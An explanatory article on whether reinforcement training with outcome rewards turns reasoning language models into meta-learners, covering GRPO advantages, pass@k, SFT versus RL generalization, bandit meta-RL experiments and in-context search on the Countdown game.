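# Reinforcement training of reasoning models as meta-learning: search and self-correction within a chain of thought

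## Background: training on correct answers, and learning to learn

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the text that led to right answers more likely. In the simplest version of this method, the chain of thought itself is not graded. Models trained this way nevertheless check intermediate results, abandon failing approaches and start again within a single response.

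Training that rewards a model only for correct answers might teach it those answers or a way of finding them. *Optimizing LLM test-time compute involves solving a meta-RL problem* (Setlur, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between learning "what" to answer and learning "how". Its example is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard tool in proofs. A model that has learned how to use the inequality should be able to guess that it might help with an unfamiliar problem, try it, and check whether it works. The paper treats training such a model as meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which is reinforcement learning over many tasks that produces a policy able to adapt within a new one. On this reading, slow changes to the model's weights over thousands of problems produce a fast procedure that runs within each problem while the weights stay fixed. In one theory from neuroscience,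 dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way.

The meta-learning reading is attractive but may be too strong. Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do or only brings out what was already there "remains contested", according to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). Judging this requires understanding what the training does to a model, step by step, and what "learning to learn" means in a case simple enough to work out by hand.

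### The language model as a policy

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one of them, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Reinforcement learning calls any rule that assigns probabilities to actions a policy, so a language model is a policy. In Setlur and colleagues' description, the state is the problem plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. The result of each action is therefore certain, unlike a robot's movements, which may have unpredictable results. The reward is unknown because it depends on whether the answer being written is correct.

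A model's next-token probabilities are determined by its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, and its context, the text in front of it at that moment. Changes to the weights carry over to every later problem, while changes to the context last only until the current problem ends. A chain of thought works by adding to the context, which changes the probabilities of the text that follows. For example, once a small model working on 17 × 24 has written "17 × 20 = 340", the correct total is much more probable than it was at the start, though no weight has changed.

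### Imitation and reinforcement

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect problems together with good solutions and adjust the weights so that each token of the solution becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. For a problem $x$ with solution $y$, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. This is imitation. Every token in the solution counts equally, and the loss has no term for a bad solution. Most reasoning models go through some of it: Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe SFT on long chains of thought as a crucial foundation for today's systems.

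Reinforcement learning has the model write its own solutions and then scores them. The score that matters here is the outcome reward, usually 0 or 1, given only for whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts imitation and reinforcement into one expression for how training changes the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} GC \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

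Here $q$ is a question, $o$ an answer to it, $\mathcal{D}$ the source of the answers, and $GC$ a coefficient that weights the training update for each token. In SFT the answers come from outside the model and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning the answers come from the current model, and the coefficient can be negative. An intermediate method samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. DeepSeek's researchers ran two versions of this method on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Early in training, sampling from a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as sampling from the current model, but it did clearly worse later, once the two had drifted apart. So part of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from keeping the training answers up to date with the model, which is separate from punishing errors.

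### One training step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025) then used in *DeepSeek-R1* to train its reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect at each token. GRPO avoids the need for that network by sampling a group of answers to the same problem and comparing them with one another.

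Suppose the small model writes eight answers to 17 × 24, and two of them end in the correct 408. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each answer then receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers, with weight 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, with weight 0.58. To keep the step small, the objective gives no credit for moving a token's probability further in the favored direction once it has changed by a set fraction since sampling, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

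Every token in an answer receives the same push, whether or not the step it belongs to is correct. For example, a successful answer might read "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 58, the total is 398; checking, 17 × 4 is really 68, so the total is 408." The false "58" receives the same +1.73 as the check that corrected it, while a correct "17 × 20 is 340" in a failed answer receives −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's push by its length, so a token in a long answer is pushed less than one in a short answer. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, an answer could run to 32,768 tokens and later to twice that. The only reward for all this text was a correctness score, plus an equally weighted score for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags.

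The model can still learn from credit this coarse because errors in the credit partly cancel across answers. Suppose a habit of rechecking the multiplication appears in one of the two correct answers and one of the six wrong ones. If the answers are of similar length, the pushes on that habit sum to 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15, and it becomes more common. A stock phrase that appears in one of the correct answers and three of the wrong ones is equally common in both groups, so its pushes sum to zero. A habit therefore spreads if it is associated with success in the sampled answers, whether or not it caused that success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) works this out in general and arrives at the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its association with reproductive success. On language models trained with GRPO,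 the equation's estimates closely tracked how traits rose and fell. Outcome reward can thus spread a habit of checking that no one asked for, but it can also spread a verbal tic that was more common in correct answers without helping to produce them.

The size of the push depends on how many answers in the group succeed:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
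|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A problem that the model always solves contributes nothing, which seems right. A problem that it never solves also contributes nothing, which is a serious limitation because the outcome reward can only strengthen what the model already manages sometimes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, among the remaining problems, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to those the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Later recipes changed this step, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, dropped the division and filtered out groups whose rewards were all identical. The French company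 Mistral, which developed Magistral, subtracted the group mean but took the standard deviation over a whole batch of problems.

### Counting successes over several samples

The same eight answers serve to define the usual measures of performance. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, here 2/8 or 25%. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ samples for each problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

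$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the proportion of $k$-sized draws that contain no correct answer at all. With $n = 8$ and $c = 2$, pass@2 comes to 46% and pass@4 to 79%. Treating 25% as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.75⁴ would give only 68% for four samples, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

Their own model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k is a generous measure, though, because it amounts to letting an oracle who has seen the tests pick the best of $k$ attempts. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems within a hundred samples. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per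 token, that program worked for 44.5% of the problems. For about a third of the problems, then, the model had written a working program but the researchers' rule did not select it.

Majority voting chooses an answer without an oracle by having the model answer many times and taking the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with 40 samples per question on PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% for a single most-likely answer to 74.4%. The method relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones. If the six failures at 17 × 24 produced six different numbers, 408 would win with two votes, but if three of them made the same mistake and produced 398, that would win instead.

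None of this involves learning between attempts, because each sample starts from only the problem and can't use earlier samples.

### Do the answers or the methods carry over?

Changing the rules after training directly tests whether a model has learned answers or methods. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this with two tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In text navigation, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered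 it to 1.3%.

That last number seems to reflect a model still answering in compass points more than poor navigation. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of the failure to training on one fixed wording of the instructions, which models keep following when the instructions change. When they varied the prompts and included chains of thought in the training solutions, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. Chu and colleagues also began every reinforcement run from a model that had already had some SFT, and a verifier gave the model feedback between attempts, so their result does not necessarily apply to a model working alone.

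Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT had given both methods comparable data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks in areas including science, planning and multilingual reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem fell short, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT received as many correct solutions as the reinforcement run had produced, about 39,000, the gap nearly closed, and it disappeared after the researchers added some 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers. They suggest that failed attempts still contain sound intermediate steps, which GRPO makes less likely along with the rest of the attempt. Larger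 sets of solutions also covered more of the rare methods among the 138 solution methods the researchers counted, and those rare methods helped on the other tasks.

The slogan that SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes is therefore too strong. The variety of solutions seems to matter at least as much as the training objective. Reinforcement learning still deserves some credit, because the mixture that beat it drew nine tenths of its text from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the SFT model was learning from solutions first found through reinforcement learning. Good transfer to new subjects, from either method, only partly answers the opening question, since a model could do better on new problems because it has acquired a richer stock of fixed moves. A model learns within a problem only if what it does later depends, usefully, on how its earlier steps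 turned out.

### Two levers

A game with two levers is about the smallest case that shows the difference. One lever always gives a reward of 1, and the other always gives 0. The rewarding lever is chosen at random for each task, and the player gets ten pulls per task.

A player who always pulls the left lever collects 10 in half the tasks and nothing in the other half, which averages 5 less than a player who knows in advance which lever pays. Always pulling the right lever does no better, and neither does pulling at random. A player who starts with either lever and switches after a failure averages only 0.5 less, because the first pull fails half the time and every later pull pays. No policy can improve on this, because nothing distinguishes the levers before the first pull.

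Suppose reinforcement learning over thousands of such tasks produced the switching policy. The outer loop is the process that adjusted the weights from task to task. The inner loop is what the finished policy does within one task, where the weights stay fixed and the result of the first pull determines the second. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the outer loop as learning a learning algorithm and the inner loop as that algorithm running. Left pays in only half the tasks, so storing "left pays" in the weights would not help, but the outer loop can store "switch after a failure". If the left lever paid in every task, always pulling left would work just as well, and training would not favor developing an inner loop. The same is true when a model can get by on remembered answers.

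The first pull is exploration, an action whose value lies partly in what it reveals. The later pulls are exploitation, the use of what the player has found out. With these levers a single pull reveals everything. If one paid 60% of the time and the other 40%, a failure would be weak evidence, and the player would have to decide how many pulls to spend on finding out. Cumulative regret measures how well a policy handles this trade. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, define it for a task $b$ over $T$ pulls as

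$$R_T(b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^*(b) - \mu_{a_t}(b)\big),$$

where $\mu^*(b)$ is the expected payout of the best lever and $\mu_{a_t}(b)$ that of the lever pulled at step $t$. The fixed policy's average regret grows by half a reward with every pull, to 5 after ten pulls and 50 after a hundred. The switching policy's stays at 0.5 however long the task goes on. A flat curve of this kind is the mark of a policy that has learned something within the task.

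Wang and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce such a policy. They trained a small recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from each step to the next, on 20,000 tasks. Each task consisted of a hundred pulls on two levers, with newly drawn chances of paying. At every step the network received its last action and the resulting reward. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new tasks. Its regret was lower than that of two standard hand-designed strategies, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, but higher than that of the Gittins index, the optimal method for this setting. They also trained networks on linked levers, where the chance of one paying is 1 minus the chance of the other. The two-lever game is the extreme case of this. A general-purpose strategy that treats the levers separately ignores half of what each pull reveals,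 while an inner loop trained on such tasks can use all of it.

In the same month, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) reported similar results in *RL²*, using a similar design. They trained the network to maximize its total reward over the whole task, which is equivalent to minimizing cumulative regret. With five levers and a hundred pulls, it collected 78.7 on average, against 78.3 for a practical approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulling. With fifty levers and five hundred pulls, it collected only 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins approximation. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate records of the Gittins strategy, and it then did as well as Gittins. The network could therefore represent the better procedure, but the outer loop had failed to find it. This also shows that an inner loop can come from imitation as well as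 from reward, which fits what Hou and colleagues saw in language models.

Beck and colleagues note that meta-RL needs far more data than ordinary training because it has to produce a whole learning procedure, and that this procedure may work poorly on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

Reasoning models fit most of this picture. Each mathematics problem is a task, GRPO is the outer loop, and the growing chain of thought corresponds to the recurrent network's internal state. But the network in the lever experiments also received its reward as an input after every pull, and when Wang and colleagues removed that input and changed nothing else, performance dropped to chance. A language model that has just written 398 gets no such feedback, so any signal to try again has to come from its own further text.

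## When a single chain of thought counts as learning within a task

A model that writes 398, flags it as possibly wrong and then works out 408 resembles the lever player who switches after a failure. Calling this learning within a task requires four premises, some safer to assume than others: that the model lacks information about which answers count as correct, that its chain of thought divides into episodes, that earlier episodes change later ones, and that reward at the end of the chain trains the whole procedure.

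### The four premises

In a mathematics problem, the hidden fact is which answers the grader will accept, just as the hidden fact in the lever game was which lever paid. Setlur and colleagues treat each problem as a separate reinforcement learning task with its own reward function, which the model does not know when the problem is new. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumption.

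The answer to a problem can be hidden from a model even when the problem fully determines it, as 17 × 24 does. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. Peeking through every window works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot also has a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure beyond doubt, but if it has practiced in only a few zoos, it will misread some new maps. In the training zoos the map is the better guide, because the robot can learn those maps perfectly. In a new zoo peeking is better, unless the robot reads at least 95% of new maps correctly. The otters' location is hidden from this robot, even though a better reader could find it from the map. In the same sense, the answer to a problem is hidden from a solver of limited skill. It isn't hidden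 if the model can answer the problem at sight.

The second premise borrows its terms from RL². Duan and colleagues call a series of episodes on one task a trial; the network's memory carries over between episodes and resets with each new trial. In their experiments the environment signals when an episode ends. A chain of thought has no such signal, so the researcher has to decide where to divide it. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, count an attempt, a round of checking or one branch of a search as an episode. To study a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they split its text at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, use steps of a fixed number of tokens. Xiang and colleagues also let the model break off an episode before it reaches an answer and return to any earlier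 point in its text, so their description covers tree search too. The tests below show why the choice of where to divide the text matters.

In any language model, earlier text changes later text. *Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as if it were updating the model's weights, with each question as a task and each chain as the inner loop. The paper proves, for a simplified one-layer model, that some change of weights would have the same effect on the output as adding a token to the text, and calls this a pseudo-gradient update. But the proof shows only that such a change exists, and it would hold equally for a token that led the model toward a wrong answer. To count as learning, the added text must also be useful, which the paper's measurements address more directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues took chains that the reasoning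 model QwQ-32B wrote for AIME 2024 competition problems, inserted a prompt for the final answer at successive points, and found that the correct answer tended to become more probable along the way.

The fourth premise concerns the outer loop. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response, so training makes the false starts and checks more or less likely along with the answer. Whether this produces a good procedure depends on exactly what the score rewards.

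### Reward for every attempt, or only for the last

Let $S^1, \dots, S^K$ be successive attempts at a problem $q$, each written with the earlier ones in view. Xiang and colleagues write the two classic meta-RL objectives as

$$J_{\text{RL}^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K} r(S^j, q)\right], \qquad J_{\text{E-RL}^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(S^K, q)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over problems and over the model's own attempts. RL² adds up the reward from all $K$ attempts. E-RL² counts only the last.

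Suppose a model can answer at once, with a 40% chance of being right, and repeat that answer on every later attempt. Alternatively, it can spend its first attempt trying out methods, without answering, and then be right 70% of the time. RL² adds up the rewards from all attempts, so with two attempts it gives answering at once 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and exploring first 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. E-RL² counts only the last attempt, so it gives them 0.4 and 0.7 and favors exploring first. With three attempts, the RL² totals become 1.2 and 1.4, so RL² favors exploring first too. RL² therefore encourages exploration only when enough attempts remain to make up for the reward lost by exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this need to explore implicit. The drawback of E-RL² is that it doesn't penalize wasted attempts, so a model that wastes twenty scores as well as one that wastes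 a single attempt, if their final answers are equally good.

In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) introduced E-RL², which splits each trial into exploring and exploiting runs and sets the rewards from the exploring runs to zero when computing the weight update. The network can still read those rewards while acting. Rewarding only the last attempt is a special case of this method. They tested it in Krazy World, a grid game in which the agent must find out in each new task which colors give rewards, which block the way and which kill it. The RL² agent would find a single goal square and then stop exploring. E-RL² reached the best final score, although its results varied most early in training. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that dropping the exploration rewards makes the training signal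 sparser. Setlur and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle in language models, where a single score would come at the end of a very long text.

### What ordinary reward maximization can miss

The case for a special objective rests largely on a theoretical result by Ghosh and colleagues. When a learner knows a task's rules completely, at least one of the best policies needs no memory and always gives the same response to the same situation. Standard methods look for such a policy, but it may perform poorly in a task that the learner does not fully understand.

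They demonstrated this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and keeps guessing its label until it is right, and each wrong guess reduces its reward by 1. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. On a new picture, this agent either guessed right immediately or repeated the same wrong label at every step. They compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first failure and another that worked by elimination, moving on to the next most probable label. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the two alternatives did better on new ones. Training did not favor them, because an agent that has mastered the training pictures never needs a second guess.

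A policy that is very likely to be optimal can still do arbitrarily badly on average. The proof uses two possible worlds. In world A, which has a probability of, say, 99%, an action called "switch" earns 1 per step. In world B, it loses 1,000 per step. Always switching is the best policy in A, so it is the best policy with 99% probability. But its expected reward is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 per step, while doing nothing earns 0. The average can be made even lower because nothing limits the loss in world B.

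The version by Zhang and colleagues fits reasoning models better, because the loss can't exceed 1 when an answer is graded 0 or 1. They place equally likely candidate answers at the ends of a branching tree. A policy that can't react to failure succeeds a quarter of the time with four candidates and about once in a thousand times with 1,024. A policy that rules out each failed candidate and tries the next always succeeds eventually. The gap grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. But this policy learns whether each candidate is right when it reaches it, and the agent in the guessing game also knows when it has guessed wrong. Both arguments depend on feedback that a chain of thought lacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the text of a chain does not contain its rewards.

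### Does a reward at the end already give E-RL²?

Xiang and colleagues apply the Ghosh result to language models. A model facing a new problem is uncertain which solutions are correct, so training it to maximize reward on old problems could, in theory, leave it arbitrarily bad at new ones. They conclude that "meta-RL does not arise from standard RL" and doubt that continued reinforcement learning alone explains the advanced reasoning models of the time.

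The evidence comes from coding models trained by Gehring and colleagues. When training allowed one attempt per problem, the trained model did worse than the untrained one when both could draw many samples. When training allowed three attempts, with test results in between, the trained model used extra samples much better than the untrained one, and the advantage continued well beyond the budget used in training. "Standard RL" in this comparison means training on single attempts, which gives a model little chance to learn how to use a second one.

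A long chain of thought is different, and Xiang and colleagues partly concede this. A language model can read everything it has written and controls what it writes next, so in principle it can backtrack. The objective they recommend rewards only the solution that follows the chain, and they describe it as similar to E-RL². Outcome-reward training on long chains does the same. If we divide the chain into attempts, with the final answer in the last, the outcome reward is $r(S^K, q)$ and the update covers all the attempts, which is the same formula as E-RL². Ghosh and colleagues' result concerns policies without memory, so it does not apply to a model that conditions on all its previous text.

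The match is still incomplete. In E-RL² the experimenter fixes the number of attempts, $K$, so the agent can always explore without penalty. A language model chooses its own $K$ and may make only one attempt. Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary training can reach its optimum with a model that only recites memorized answers. If longer texts are not penalized, a model that errs and recovers can score as well as one that answers directly, so self-correction may appear, but the objective does not require it. Setlur and colleagues therefore call ambiguity a critical condition for meta-learning and suggest using so many training problems that the model has little chance to memorize them.

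In a later blog post, Setlur and Kumar argue that outcome reward mostly makes the model's existing successes more frequent when the set of problems is narrow and the budget is under about 8,000 tokens. But if the model checks answers better than it produces them and has room to write, they argue, chains with more rounds of attempting, checking and revising will end correctly more often, and training will reinforce them. On this account, Xiang and colleagues' claim is right about training on single short solutions but too strong about long chains. Outcome reward makes an inner loop possible but doesn't guarantee one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an obvious place to look for one.

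### Is it learning if no new evidence comes in?

In a bandit task, each lever pull gives the player new information about the world. But everything a model writes while working out 17 × 24 comes from the question, its weights and the random draws that pick each token. One can fairly object that this is computation and that calling it learning adds nothing to the description.

Setlur and colleagues reply that a chain can sharpen the model's own belief about which answer is right. In their terms, as the chain grows, its text should share more information with the correct answer, given the problem. This can't be literally true, because the problem already fixes the answer and leaves no uncertainty to remove. The claim makes sense only relative to the beliefs of a model that can't see all the consequences of what it has read, and Setlur and colleagues grant that the argument needs more formal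 work.

The reply is a good one for such a model. Suppose the model has written 398 and tests whether 17 divides it. Since 17 × 23 = 391, 17 does not divide 398, so 398 must be wrong. The model did not have that result before it did the division, much as the player did not know what the lever would pay before pulling it. The result eliminates one candidate and leaves the others, as a failed guess does in the clothing game.

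Unlike the player, who can't be mistaken about whether the lever paid, the model can get the division wrong, perhaps through the same weakness that produced 398. Its evidence is therefore only as reliable as its checking. For this reason, Setlur and colleagues require a verification-generation gap, meaning that the model must be better at checking answers than at producing them. Without some gain in information, they say, the scheme "drops down to a standard RL problem" with a larger computing budget. The meta-learning reading still holds despite the objection, but only for models and problems where the checks give useful information.

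### Three working tests

Another objection is that the definition covers nearly everything. Any model with a memory, trained on many tasks, has weights that change slowly and a context that changes fast. Liu and colleagues fit supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning into the same two-loop scheme, and a description that covers every way of training a language model can't explain what is special about one of them. The definition should therefore require more than two loops, and three additional tests seem reasonable.

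Accuracy should rise with more episodes while the weights stay fixed. Stadie and colleagues used a similar test, measuring the gap between an agent's first performance in a new environment and its performance after one update. Ordinary reinforcement learning shows virtually no gap after so little experience. For a chain of thought, one can cut the text after a given number of episodes and make the model answer immediately. Qu and colleagues did this and found that adding episodes did not steadily improve the answers, and that on harder problems a few episodes followed by a majority vote often did better for the same amount of compute. They attribute this to outcome reward, but the model in their case study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, which could also be the cause. Their finding seems to conflict with the rising curves of Liu and colleagues,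 who tested a different model and measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

**The gain should depend on the content of the earlier episodes, not only on their length.** More text means more computation, which may help regardless of what the text contains. A direct check would be to replace the earlier episodes with equally long passages from another problem and see whether the gain disappears. In the coding experiments that Xiang and colleagues discuss, the researchers replaced the feedback between attempts with feedback on an unrelated problem. The trained model still improved over successive attempts, but less than with the real feedback, so part of the gain depended on the feedback's content. The rest could come from the model rereading its own code or having another try.

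Phrases of self-doubt are no substitute for this test, because a model can produce them without becoming more accurate. Xiang and colleagues gave several models mathematics problems with plain instructions, and fewer than 0.5% of the solutions included an admission of error or doubt. With instructions to think aloud and verify, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 25.67%. Accuracy did not consistently improve, and answers that followed a self-correction were more likely to be wrong. This does not show that self-correction did harm, since harder problems may well cause both the doubts and the errors.

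**The gain should carry over to new problems or longer budgets.** Zhang and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model has learned a procedure or memorized answers. The model earns a reward for repeating one of the tokens in its prompt exactly three times, and the test uses different tokens from training. A model trained with standard reinforcement learning memorized the training solutions and failed the test. A model trained with their method, which teaches it to drop hypotheses that its rewards contradict, learned to switch strategies and passed. Longer token budgets provide a second test, because a memorized routine of fixed length cannot use the extra tokens.

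The three tests still admit too much if any stretch of text can count as an episode. Suppose a solution to 17 × 24 computes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them. The answer becomes more reliable with each step, the later steps depend on the earlier numbers, and the method works for other products. The solution therefore passes all three tests, even though the model never tried something and found that it failed. The tests exclude such cases only if an episode must be an attempt at the problem, or a check on an attempt, whose result could have been different and changed what the model did next.

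### Four hard cases

A one-line answer has no earlier episode to learn from, so it has no inner loop. With only one episode ($K = 1$), RL² and E-RL² both reduce to ordinary reward maximization. The model may still answer new problems very well, but that skill comes from the outer loop alone.

Majority voting over independent samples fails the second test because no sample can use the others, even though accuracy can rise with every sample added. A vote also can't return an answer that no sample reached. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, examined cases where all eight attempts are wrong, so the vote always scores zero. A model that reads the eight attempts before answering can do better, and it could have an inner loop even though others wrote the earlier episodes, but it has to make good use of them. On AIME 2025 problems, Qwen3-4B answered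 32.9% correctly after reading eight wrong attempts, and 71.7% when it reasoned at length without them. The wrong attempts seem to have lowered its accuracy.

An agent that gets real feedback over repeated attempts is the closest analogue to the original RL² network, and the objection about evidence does not apply to it. In *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model with frozen weights played the same text adventure six times. After each game, a second model read the record and rewrote the player's instructions. An outer loop revised the guidance given to that second model, keeping a new version only if it led to more improvement on validation tasks. The score weights the games from 1 to 6, so the last game counts for 6/21 of the total. This weighting falls between those of RL² and E-RL².

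On three games not used in this training, the system scored 0.414. The same two models scored 0.286 with untrained guidance, and a player that never adapted scored 0.228. All three had the same number of attempts, so the comparison is good evidence that the outer loop helped. Reflecting on failures did not always help. On the training games, an agent using Reflexion, a hand-designed reflection method, scored 0.173, below the 0.195 of the player that never adapted. The system differs from a reasoning model in that no weights change, even in the outer loop, which produces a piece of text. Lou and colleagues mention three systems, LaMer, MR-Search and LSE, that use reinforcement learning to train comparable skills into the weights.

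The last case is a model whose weights change at test time. Wu and colleagues take several attempts at a problem and run a few steps of gradient descent on them, adjusting a small set of added weights while the main model stays frozen. The adjusted model then answers from the question alone, so the attempts can affect its answer only through the weights. An outer loop, using either imitation or GRPO, trains the initial values of the added weights so that these steps will help. When all the attempts were wrong, the method still recovered many correct answers but scored about five points lower on average than the same model reasoning at length. It scored 7 to 10 points higher than that baseline when a minority of the attempts were right.

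This is meta-learning by any ordinary standard, since one process learns within the problem and another has trained it to do so. It falls outside the interpretation of reasoning models as meta-learners only because that interpretation requires the weights to stay fixed and everything learned about a problem to be held in the text. Meta-learning requires an outer loop in either case. If a developer fine-tunes a model on the problem at hand without having trained it to benefit from such fine-tuning, the model learns within the task, but no meta-learning has taken place.

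## Search inside one chain of thought

A model performs in-context search when it tries candidate solutions, checks them and abandons the failures within its chain of thought, with no outside program deciding what to try next. This is probably the clearest form an inner loop could take, since the failures remain in the context and can influence the next attempt.

Search inside one chain of thought resembles two other uses of extra computation. In independent sampling, which majority voting relies on, a model makes many attempts, but no attempt can draw on another. In search run by an outside program, the model only suggests next steps or rates partial solutions, while the program tracks the options and picks which to extend. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, call such methods "extrinsic" and point out that they usually don't improve the model's own reasoning,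 because they operate only after training. They can also be expensive: when Xiang and colleagues ran one such program, Monte Carlo tree search, on a single mathematics problem, one search tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

### Countdown

Researchers often study in-context search with a number game called Countdown. The player must combine a few numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each exactly once, to reach a target. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of making 10 from 1, 4, 6 and 8. A model that searches in its own text might write:

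> The numbers are 1, 4, 6, 8 and the target is 10.
> 6 × 4 = 24, leaving 1, 8, 24.
> 24 − 8 = 16, leaving 1, 16.
> 16 + 1 = 17, 16 − 1 = 15, 16 × 1 = 16. None of these is 10.
> I'll go back to 1, 4, 6, 8.
> 8 − 6 = 2, leaving 1, 2, 4.
> 4 + 1 = 5, leaving 2, 5.
> 2 × 5 = 10, which is the target.

The first branch reaches a dead end at 16 and 1, and the model returns to the starting numbers. That branch counts as an episode even in the strict sense, because its failure changes what the model does next.

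Four numbers form 6 pairs, and each pair can be combined with any of 4 operations, so there are 24 possible first moves. Each first move leaves 12 second moves, and each of those leaves 4 last moves, which makes 1,152 paths. A fifth number raises the total to 46,080. Checking a finished expression for four numbers takes only three operations.

### Training on written-out search

Most text that language models learn from contains finished solutions without the failed attempts behind them. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether showing a model the failures would help. They used twelve simple search programs to write out 500,000 Countdown searches, including dead ends, and trained a 250-million-parameter model on them from scratch. The programs followed rules of thumb and skipped branches that looked unpromising, so only 57% of the searches reached the target. A second model learned only from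 correct solutions, one for each problem. On new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.27% of the problems and the second model solved 25.73%.

However, the search model used more computation than the other model. Its successful responses went through 75 states on average, while a direct solution needs three steps.

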